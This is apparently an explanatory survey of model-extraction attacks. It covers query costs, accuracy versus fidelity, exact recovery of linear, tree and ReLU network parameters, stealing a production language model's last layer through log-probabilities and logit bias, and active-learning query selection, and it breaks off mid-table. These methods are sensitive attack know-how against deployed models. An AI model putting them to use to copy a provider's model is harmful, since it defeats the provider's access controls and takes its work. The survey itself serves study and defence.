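# Extracting machine learning models with few queries, and combining extracted models to raise accuracy

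## What model extraction is and how its cost and success are measured

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its parameters (the numbers set in training) or its training data. It became a practical concern when companies began to sell predictions over the internet. These companies keep their models on their own servers and charge customers for each input, or query, sent through an application programming interface (API). A customer who collects enough pairs of queries and answers can train a second model on them and no longer need the provider. The model under attack is the victim model, and the copy is the surrogate model. Papers also call the victim the target, oracle or teacher, and the surrogate the substitute, clone or student.

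Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made the first systematic study of model extraction. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, and then attacked them from outside. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested, because models this simple can be reconstructed directly from their outputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, found one precursor from 2005 but date the main body of work from 2016.

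Much of that work is about using fewer queries, and a smaller part is about whether several surrogates together do better than one. The findings depend heavily on what counts as a query and as a good copy.

### The four stages of an extraction

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an extraction into four stages. The attacker first acquires queries, either by generating them or by taking them from a query pool, which is a collection of unlabelled inputs such as photographs from the web or published exam questions. In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real inputs and must generate every query.

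Next the attacker sends the queries to the victim and records what comes back. The third stage is training. With a query budget of B, meaning that the attacker may send B inputs, the training set is

D = {(q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, (q_B, r_B)}

where each q is a query and each r the answer used for training. That answer need not be exactly what the victim produced, since the provider may alter it before release and the attacker may rewrite it afterwards. Evaluation comes last, on inputs that played no part in the training.

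Only the second stage uses the victim model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) therefore counts the attacker's API calls and input prompts, but not anything done on the attacker's own machines, including filtering and training. This is reasonable from the provider's side, since the provider controls only access. However, it makes methods that save queries through heavy computation look more efficient than they are. An attacker can lower the count by picking better inputs in the first stage or learning more from the same answers in the third.

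### Why copy a model, and why count the queries

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's abilities without paying for the data, labelling, design and training. Spending more on a model does little to protect it from theft. For the simplest models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the number of queries depended on the number of input features, not on the size of the victim's training set.

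An attacker may extract a model for reconnaissance, to have a copy to study. With a copy of a spam filter, they can look for messages that get past it before trying any on the original. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares such a copy to a training range. A copy can also reduce the number of queries a later attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attack that reconstructs recognisable faces of the people in a face recogniser's training data. Running it directly against the victim model would have taken around 800,000 queries for all 40 people. Extracting the model first took 41,216 queries, and the reconstruction then ran on the copy.

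More queries cost more money, take longer and raise the chance of getting caught. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so small models were cheap to copy. The two-class models in the same study needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents. Amazon's service took about 100 milliseconds per query and BigML's about 500, so a million queries sent one after another would take roughly 28 hours on Amazon and nearly six days on BigML, although batch requests shorten this. A longer series of queries also gives the provider more to examine. Libon and colleagues list usage quotas, rate limits, behavioural fingerprinting and the monitoring of coordinated accounts among the measures that providers use.

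### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Let v(x) be the victim's answer to input x, s(x) the surrogate's answer, and y the true answer. For a test set of N inputs, the two common measures of success are

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = v(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets holds and zero if it does not. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate is right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Functional equivalence is a much stricter condition:

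s(x) = v(x) for every possible input x

Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can recover at most the function it computes, because different parameters can compute the same function. In many neural networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.

Suppose a victim is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs. The surrogate agrees with it on 820 of those 900, and on 50 of the 100 that the victim gets wrong. The surrogate is right on 20 of the other 50 inputs that the victim gets wrong.

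| Victim | Surrogate | Inputs | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 820 | yes | yes |
| right | wrong | 80 | no | no |
| wrong | same wrong answer | 50 | no | yes |
| wrong | right | 20 | yes | no |
| wrong | another wrong answer | 30 | no | no |

Fidelity is (820 + 50) / 1,000, or 87%. Accuracy is (820 + 20) / 1,000, or 84%, against the victim's own 90%.

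Accuracy and fidelity do not determine each other. If the victim were right on all 130 inputs where the two models disagree, the surrogate's accuracy would be 77%. If the surrogate instead corrected all 100 of the victim's errors and was wrong on only the other 30 inputs, its accuracy would be 97%, with fidelity still at 87%. Tramèr and colleagues note that a surrogate can be right more often than the victim and still match it rather poorly.

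Accuracy and fidelity are nevertheless close in many experiments. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training on 250 of the victim's answers gave a surrogate with 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% fidelity, and training on 4,000 gave 86.51% and 87.37%. The two measures can differ only slightly when the victim is so rarely wrong. They can differ much more on harder tasks, where the victim makes more mistakes.

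Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. In another experiment by the same team, on pictures of clothing, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on images of uniformly random pixels. The second figure matters mainly when someone claims to have recovered the victim model's function, rather than just a model that classifies clothing well. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends testing such claims on uniformly sampled inputs, because a decision tree may have branches that no natural test input reaches.

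Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean what this report calls fidelity. An extracted model's accuracy means little without the victim's accuracy for comparison, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) notes in its guidelines for evaluating attacks on image classifiers.

Both measures must be looser for language models, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Liu and colleagues score a surrogate's capability on held-out tasks and separately report its fidelity to the victim's behaviour. When they compared six attacks under matched conditions, the ranking of the attacks depended on which measure they used.

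### What an answer can contain

A classifier may return only the class it predicts, such as "cat", which is called a hard label. A soft label gives a probability or score for every class, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for lynx and 0.05 for dog. Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Others return logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A service may also return an explanation, such as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction.

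A language model returns text made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and some APIs also return the probability of each token. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers have restricted this output because of the risk of extraction, and OpenAI shows customers a summary of its reasoning models' intermediate steps rather than the steps themselves.

A surrogate generally learns more from 1,000 soft labels than from 1,000 hard labels because soft labels carry more information, but both count as 1,000 queries. This makes results hard to compare across papers. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on image classifiers by the data available to the attacker, the type of answer, and whether the surrogate shared the victim's architecture. That gave 24 combinations, of which a quarter contained no papers and none contained more than 11. They argue that a comparison is fair only within one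 combination, which would rule out most of the comparisons a reader might want to make between published query counts.

### Requests, tokens and money

When an image classifier charges a flat price per image, the bill rises in proportion to the number of requests. Language model providers usually charge by the token, and more for output than for input, so the same number of requests can cost very different amounts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025 as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 10,000 requests of 200 tokens each, with answers of 50 tokens, use 2.5 million tokens and cost $1.60. If the answers are 2,000 tokens long, the same requests use 22 million tokens and cost $32.80, which is about nine times as many tokens and twenty times the price.

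Providers also charge for reasoning tokens, which a model produces before it answers and which may not appear in the visible answer. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which concerns a different kind of attack, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced roughly eight times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced none on the same work. The cost of a thousand answers can therefore differ widely between two victim models with similar list prices.

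Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of API calls an attacker can make from the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. An attacker with 1,000 prompts and 5,000 calls can send each prompt five times, or resend only the prompts that drew a poor answer the first time. Good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, so the attacker may run out of prompts before running out of money for calls. Most evaluations of defences against distillation ignore this distinction and send every prompt exactly once.

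A query budget is also only an upper limit on what an attack needs. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that a paper may set a budget of 50,000 queries although the surrogate stopped improving much earlier, and that few papers give enough detail to tell. They add that the total should include any queries the attacker uses to label a validation set for checking the surrogate during training. *SoK* proposes plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing methods by how many each needs to reach the same fidelity. This seems the right test of any claim to have saved queries, because a single final score doesn't show how many were saved.

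### Distillation, active learning and ensembles

Extraction methods borrow heavily from three older techniques. One is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually to get a small model that performs almost as well as a large one. Companies routinely distill models they own, often with access to the large model's original training data. Training a surrogate on a victim model's answers is distillation without the owner's permission, and usually without access to the original training data.

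In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, to get the most from a limited number of labels. A human expert usually provides the labels. In extraction, the victim model provides them by answering queries, so a method that halves the number of labels a learner needs may also halve the number of queries.

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined into one answer, for instance by majority vote. An attacker can train several surrogates on the same recorded answers, which takes computing time but no further queries, or copy several different victims, which requires querying each one. An ensemble may raise accuracy but lower fidelity. In the worked example, the surrogate shares 50 errors with its victim. If a vote corrected those errors and changed no other answers, accuracy would rise from 84% to 89% and fidelity would fall from 87% to 82%.

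## Recovering parameters exactly, and the fewest queries theory allows

Each answer from a victim model rules out some of the models that it might be. If an answer can take k different values, one query sorts the candidate models into at most k groups, and q queries sort them into at most k^q groups. To tell N candidates apart, an attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log_k N

queries in the worst case. This holds even for an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers and has unlimited computing power.

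A victim model might take a whole number from 1 to 1,023 and answer "yes" at or above some threshold and "no" below it. The threshold has 1,024 possible positions, counting the one where every answer is "no". With two possible answers per query, the bound is log₂ 1,024 = 10 queries, which binary search achieves. The attacker repeatedly queries the middle number and keeps the half of the range that contains the threshold. Each hard label halves the number of candidate positions, leaving one after ten queries.

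Random queries do much worse, and ten of them leave about 170 possible thresholds on average. Finding the threshold exactly takes about 1,535 random queries on average, because the attacker has to draw both of the neighbouring numbers between which the answer changes. In general, narrowing the threshold down to a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen queries or about 2/ε random ones.

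The counting bound is a minimum, and some models take far more queries to extract. Suppose that each of 1,024 candidates answers "yes" to exactly one input, a different input for each candidate. A "no" then rules out only one candidate, so the attacker may need 1,023 queries, although the bound is still 10. A decision tree with a branch that very few inputs reach poses the same problem. The bound is lower when each answer can take more values. A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, which lowers the bound for 1,024 candidates to two queries.

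### Extraction as active learning

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. The attacker knows the class of models that the victim belongs to, such as all linear classifiers on d features, but not which member it is. After at most q queries the attacker outputs a surrogate s. The procedure is an ε-extraction attack with complexity q and confidence γ if, for every victim v in the class,

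Pr[Err(s) ≤ ε] ≥ γ

where Err measures how far s is from v. The measure depends on the class. It may be the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, or the distance between their weight vectors. The words "for every victim" make the definition demanding, because most published experiments show only that a method worked on the particular victims its inventors tried.

Unlike most users of active learning, an attacker can get a label for any input, including meaningless ones that would confuse a human expert. Learning theorists had already studied this setting, called query synthesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any query synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries, so decades of results on learning apply directly to extraction.

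Their main example is the halfspace, a linear classifier that answers "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. Learning one from random labelled examples takes on the order of d/ε of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm that chooses its queries needs on the order of d·log(1/ε), because each query can rule out roughly half of the boundaries that remain possible, as in the threshold example. In their experiments, 900 hard labels were enough to recover the weight vector of a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features to within a distance of 0.0001. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the labels cost nine cents.

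Reducing the number of queries from 1/ε to log(1/ε) requires reliable answers and, at every step, a query that splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly. No such query exists for the class in which each candidate outputs "yes" on only one input. Boolean decision trees are an intermediate case. The algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite for them needs a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε, which is far more than logarithmic when ε is small.

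Unreliable answers matter to different degrees. If the victim flips each label independently with a fixed probability ρ below one half, the logarithm survives, and the cost grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ)². With 40% of the labels flipped, the digit classifier took 36,546 queries, or $3.65, about forty times as many as before. The damage is worse when no model in the attacker's class fits all the answers, as happens when someone fits a linear surrogate to a victim that isn't linear. Let ν be the share of answers that even the best model in the class gets wrong. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the problem, the cost of coming within ε of that best model is

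(ν + ε)·d/ε² for random examples, and ν²·d/ε² for chosen queries.

With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,100d and 100d. Choosing the queries still reduces the number needed by a factor of eleven, but halving ε now roughly quadruples both numbers.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a victim that draws a slightly different linear model from a distribution for each answer. Their query synthesis algorithms failed against it, but learning from random queries still worked. An attacker who concentrates queries near the boundary relies on the answers that this victim randomises most.

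The same team also attacked kernel support vector machines, which separate classes with a curved boundary. Tramèr and colleagues had located boundary points by searching along lines, which took several queries per point. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead generated random inputs and queried only the one on which the current surrogate was least certain, which cut the number of queries by factors of 5 to 224. This result is experimental and has no theoretical guarantee, and the same is true of active learning with deep networks.

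### Solving equations with soft labels

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, computes a weighted sum of its d features and squeezes it into a probability:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b))

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The attacker chose x and received p, so the left side is a known number. The right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns w₁, …, w_d and b. Each soft label therefore gives one linear equation, and the soft labels for d + 1 suitably different inputs determine all the parameters.

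With two features, suppose the victim returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.182 for (0, 1). The left sides are −1.0, 1.0 and −1.5. The first equation gives b = −1, the second gives w₁ = 2 and the third gives w₂ = −0.5. After three queries, the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim, up to the rounding of the scores. This is why the number of queries needed to copy the simplest models in Tramèr and colleagues' study depended on the number of features. For a model with 64 features, equation solving needs 65 soft labels, compared with the 900 hard labels of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

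If the service rounds its scores, each equation gives a range for the weighted sum instead of an exact value. A score of 0.50, rounded to two decimals, means a probability between 0.495 and 0.505, so the weighted sum lies within 0.02 of zero. A score of 0.99 means a weighted sum anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29, and a score of 1.00 gives only a lower limit of 5.29. The attacker can still recover approximate weights, especially from inputs that score near 0.5, but needs extra queries to make them precise. If the service rounds to 0 or 1, it returns only hard labels, and the attacker has to search for the boundary instead.

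### What a single counterfactual reveals

Some services explain a decision by returning a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have changed it. A bank might tell a rejected applicant the smallest change in income and debt that would have led to approval. If the model is linear, this answer can be enough to recover it completely, because the shortest path from a point to a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. The direction from the query to the counterfactual is therefore the direction of the weights, and the counterfactual is a point on the boundary.

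Suppose the victim's boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. For the query (3, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is (1.8, 0.6). Subtracting the query from that point gives (−1.2, 0.6), which is proportional to the weights (2, −1). Substituting (1.8, 0.6) into 2x₁ − x₂ gives the 3 on the right-hand side.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of queries depends on how the service measures distance. If the measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is, the attacker needs one counterfactual, plus one ordinary query if they don't yet know which side of the boundary is "yes". With other measures, one counterfactual may not reveal the boundary's direction. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the nearest counterfactual to (3, 0) in the example is (2, 1), and the difference (−1, 1) reveals only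 the signs of the weights. A second counterfactual gives another point on the boundary, and in two dimensions two points determine a line. In p dimensions the paper's procedure takes p + 1 counterfactuals, if the first query doesn't lie on the boundary.

Robust counterfactuals, which keep a safety margin from the boundary, roughly double these numbers. The attacker needs one robust counterfactual and one ordinary query, or p + 1 of each. These bounds all apply to logistic regression even when the service hides its scores, but they assume that the service returns the exact nearest counterfactual and accepts any real-valued input.

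*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) recovers decision trees by dividing the input space into boxes. The algorithm queries the centre of a box and requests the nearest counterfactual inside it. Each feature that differs between the two points reveals a value at which the tree splits, so the algorithm cuts the box there and repeats the process on each piece. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same answer and the algorithm has found a leaf. At the end it has a copy of the tree and a proof that the copy is exact.

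They compare its cost with that of an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it. For a tree with n split values spread evenly over m features, the ratio between the two can reach

(2(1 + n/m)^m − 1) / (2n + 1)

With 20 split values on 2 features, this is 241 queries against 41, a ratio of about six. With the same 20 split values spread over 10 features, it is 118,097 against 41, a ratio of nearly 2,900. Khouna and colleagues proved that no method that divides the space in this way has a better worst case.

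Typical trees needed far fewer queries. In experiments on public datasets, such as income and credit records, the algorithm used orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, the only earlier method that recovered trees exactly. That attack also requires the service to identify the leaf behind each answer. The new algorithm copied random forests (collections of trees that vote) as well, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest because many of the trees were redundant. However, each query requires the service to find the exact nearest counterfactual within a region that the attacker specifies, or certify that there isn't one, and an ordinary prediction API does neither.

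### How a ReLU network reveals its weights

A service may also explain an answer by returning its gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input feature. One gradient contains all the weights of a linear model. *SoK* reports that Milli and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. The saving is smaller when measured against the counting bound, because the gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers.

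An attacker who receives precise scores can estimate gradients even if the service doesn't return them, by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. Jagielski and colleagues used this method to extract neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0), so it is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. The network's output is a linear function of its input until a unit switches on or off, at which point the slope changes abruptly.

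Suppose a unit computes max(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 8, 0) and the network multiplies its output by 3. At the input (2, 1) the sum is zero, and the unit switches on if either input increases. As x₁ increases through this point, the slope of the network's output jumps by 3 × 2 = 6. As x₂ increases, it jumps by 3 × 4 = 12. The other units have the same slope on both sides of the point, so they don't affect the jumps. The ratio of 6 to 12 shows that the second weight is twice the first, and since the unit switches at (2, 1), it must switch along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. The scale of the weights stays unknown, but it doesn't affect the function.

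Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to deeper networks. They compared extraction to breaking a cipher, since both recover hidden numbers from chosen inputs and their outputs. Once attackers have the first layer's weights, they can compute its outputs for any input, then attack the second layer as if it were the first, and so on through the network. In parallel work, Rolnick and Kording also attacked deeper networks, but their method needed many more queries.

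| Network (inputs, hidden layers, output) | Parameters | Earlier attack | Queries, earlier attack | Queries, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 602,000 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording | 4.2 million | 66,000 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Kording | 34 million, without success | 140,000 |
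| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | none | none | 371,000 |

The paper's headline claim of 100 times fewer queries applies to the networks with two hidden layers. On the networks with one hidden layer, the new attack used at least twice as many queries as its predecessor but recovered the weights more precisely. On the smallest of these, the largest error in any weight fell from about 0.3 to less than a billionth.

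Even so, three million queries is a lot for a small classifier of handwritten digits, at about 30 queries per parameter. The counting bound is only about 47,000 queries, because specifying 100,480 parameters to about 30 bits each takes roughly three million bits, and each 64-bit score can supply up to 64 of them. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit arbitrary inputs and sees every score at 64-bit precision.

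In deeper networks, it is also hard to determine each unit's sign. The units max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0) bend by the same amount at the same place, so the jump in slope doesn't reveal on which side of the bend the unit is active. In most cases, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try the possible combinations of signs, of which there are 2^256 for a layer of 256 units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to determine the signs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. They applied the method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, still using full-precision scores.

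### Exact recovery from hard labels

With hard labels, the attacker can't see the slope. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack that didn't need it. The attack worked on networks with at most four hidden units and took exponential time to find the signs. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), later that year, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovered a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units in four layers.

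The method relies on the shape of the boundary between two classes. In a ReLU network this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by searching between an input that the victim labels "dog" and one that it labels "car", then moves along the flat piece until the boundary bends. The angle of the bend gives information about the unit that switched, much as the jump in slope does when the attacker can see scores.

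A polynomial number of queries may still be very large. A hard label with ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so specifying 935,370 parameters to 20 bits each would take at least 5.6 million queries.

The attack also misses any unit that has no effect on the boundary. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues considered such failures unlikely in normally trained networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. A single unit that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker has to see the unit switch off to learn its weights, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. On this analysis, the attack runs in polynomial time on only some networks.

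More recent work has mainly reduced the computation. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes the step that groups bends by the unit that caused them several orders of magnitude faster, and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small, older image classifier. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deal with victims whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. The second covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

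### The last layer of a language model

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. It derives all these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden dimension h. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix W with one row per token:

scores = W · (hidden state)

Every score vector is a combination of the same h columns of W, however many tokens there are. If h were 2, all the score vectors would lie in a single plane, and any third vector would be a combination of two others. An attacker can find h by collecting score vectors for many prompts and counting how many are independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches h. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, but the remaining variation drops sharply after h dimensions.

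Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models whose dimensions were public. Their estimates were within one of the true dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The same score vectors also reveal W, up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

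Commercial APIs didn't return full score vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full vector, using about one query for every four scores. With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost | Cost of the whole last layer |
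|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The attacks used an enormous number of queries, but each was only a few tokens long, so two million of them cost about a dollar. A limit on the number of requests would have hindered the attacks more than the price did.

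OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had suggested, among other measures, that providers stop customers from using score adjustments and log-probabilities in the same request, which would raise the cost about tenfold. Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if customers can still adjust scores. Their best attack without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

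### Why no one has copied a whole large model this way

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, W contains 131 million of about 7 billion parameters, or 2%. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it contains 0.4%. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because they are nonlinear and counting independent vectors no longer works. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the shape of the recovered hidden states can reveal an architectural bottleneck one layer deeper, though not the weights there.

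Carlini, Paleka and colleagues give several reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't transfer to language models either. Language models accept tokens, and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Most use smoother functions than the ReLU, so there are no sharp switching points to find. They also contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle, and their outputs have limited precision.

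Exact recovery is difficult even for ordinary image classifiers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work on relatively small or simple networks, and rules them out for its own convolutional models, which are larger and use 16-bit numbers. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) had privileged access to the victim's gradients, internal activations and parameters, but recovered no ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of the largest synthetic network tested. It recovered 51 to 57 units there when the network used leaky ReLUs, which let a weak signal through when they are off.

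The counting bound for a hypothetical model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters is about 96 billion output tokens, because the parameters contain 1.6 trillion bits and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A large company could afford that many tokens, but no known method comes anywhere near the bound for such a model. Attackers who want a large model's abilities instead train a surrogate to approximate its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues leave open whether stealing exact parameters adds to the threat that distillation already poses.

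## Choosing queries from a pool of real data

An attacker may have a pool of 100,000 photographs and a query budget that covers only a fraction of them. The simplest approach is to send the victim model a random sample. Selection methods instead use the surrogate's predictions to look for the inputs whose answers would improve the surrogate most. In theory, selection can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for linear classifiers and a few other simple models. For neural networks, only experiments can show how much it helps.

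### The selection loop

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, described a loop that they published the following year as *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). It runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a first batch at random from the pool, sends it to the victim and records the answers.
2. They train a surrogate on these answers.
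3. They run the surrogate on every input left in the pool.
4. They score each input with a selection rule and send the best-scoring ones to the victim.
5. They add the new answers to the training set, retrain the surrogate and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 take place on the attacker's own machines, so scoring the whole pool costs computing time but no queries.

Pal and colleagues spent 20% of the budget on a random validation set, 10% on the first batch, and the remaining 70% in ten equal rounds. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the selection rule therefore chose only 14,000, or 1,400 per round, which limits how far even a perfect rule could improve on a random draw. They trained the surrogate from scratch after each batch, so one extraction took eleven training runs.

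### Rules for scoring the pool

The most common rule selects the inputs on which the surrogate's prediction is least certain. If the surrogate gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_k to the k classes, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_k ln p_k)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same probability. For three images and three classes, it comes to:

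| Image | Surrogate's probabilities | Entropy | Gap between the top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The entropy rule queries C first, then B, then A. Another common rule, margin sampling, picks the input with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. It ranks B and C equally, though one may be more useful than the other. B lies close to the boundary between two particular classes, so the victim's answer would help to place that boundary. C could lie where three classes meet, or it could be a picture unrelated to any of them.

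The k-centre rule selects a varied set of inputs. It treats each list of probabilities as a point in space and picks the input farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Suppose the attacker has already queried A, and the pool also contains an image D with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The distance from A is 0.68 for B, 0.78 for C and 1.37 for D, so the rule picks D. The entropy rule would have left D until last because the surrogate's prediction for it is so confident, but a confident prediction can be wrong, and only a query can reveal that. After D, the k-centre rule picks C, which is 0.78 from its nearest chosen point.

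Pal and colleagues also measured each image's distance to the surrogate's decision boundary directly, by computing the smallest change that would flip the surrogate's prediction. They preferred the images that needed the least change. These images can be very similar, so in another variant they shortlisted images near the boundary and used the k-centre rule to choose a varied batch from the shortlist.

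All of these rules are fixed in advance. In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the attacker instead learns a rule during the attack, by reinforcement learning. The attacker's program picks images, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of image that earned high rewards. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still used a version of this method as a standard attack. In that version, the reward comes from the loss, which measures how far the surrogate's prediction was from the victim's answer. A high loss means that the surrogate had something to learn from that image. The reward arrives only after the query, so it is useful for choosing later queries only if similar images tend to earn similar rewards.

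Orekondy and colleagues claimed only that the learned policy improved query efficiency "in certain settings". More strikingly, they found that random images from a different source than the victim's training data were enough to train a good surrogate, and they put the cost of a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API at as little as $30. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attack as relying on full soft labels and a surrogate that starts from a publicly available pretrained network.

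A further family of rules trains several surrogates and queries the inputs on which they disagree, as in *Army of Thieves* (2023).

### ActiveThief against a random draw

Pal and colleagues attacked four image classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The pool was the same for all four, a set of 100,000 small photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The victims returned hard labels, and the surrogates had the same architecture as the victims. Budgets ran from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000. The fidelity of the surrogates at the smallest and largest budgets, in percent, was:

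| Victim's task | Queries | Random | Entropy | k-centre | Boundary, then k-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
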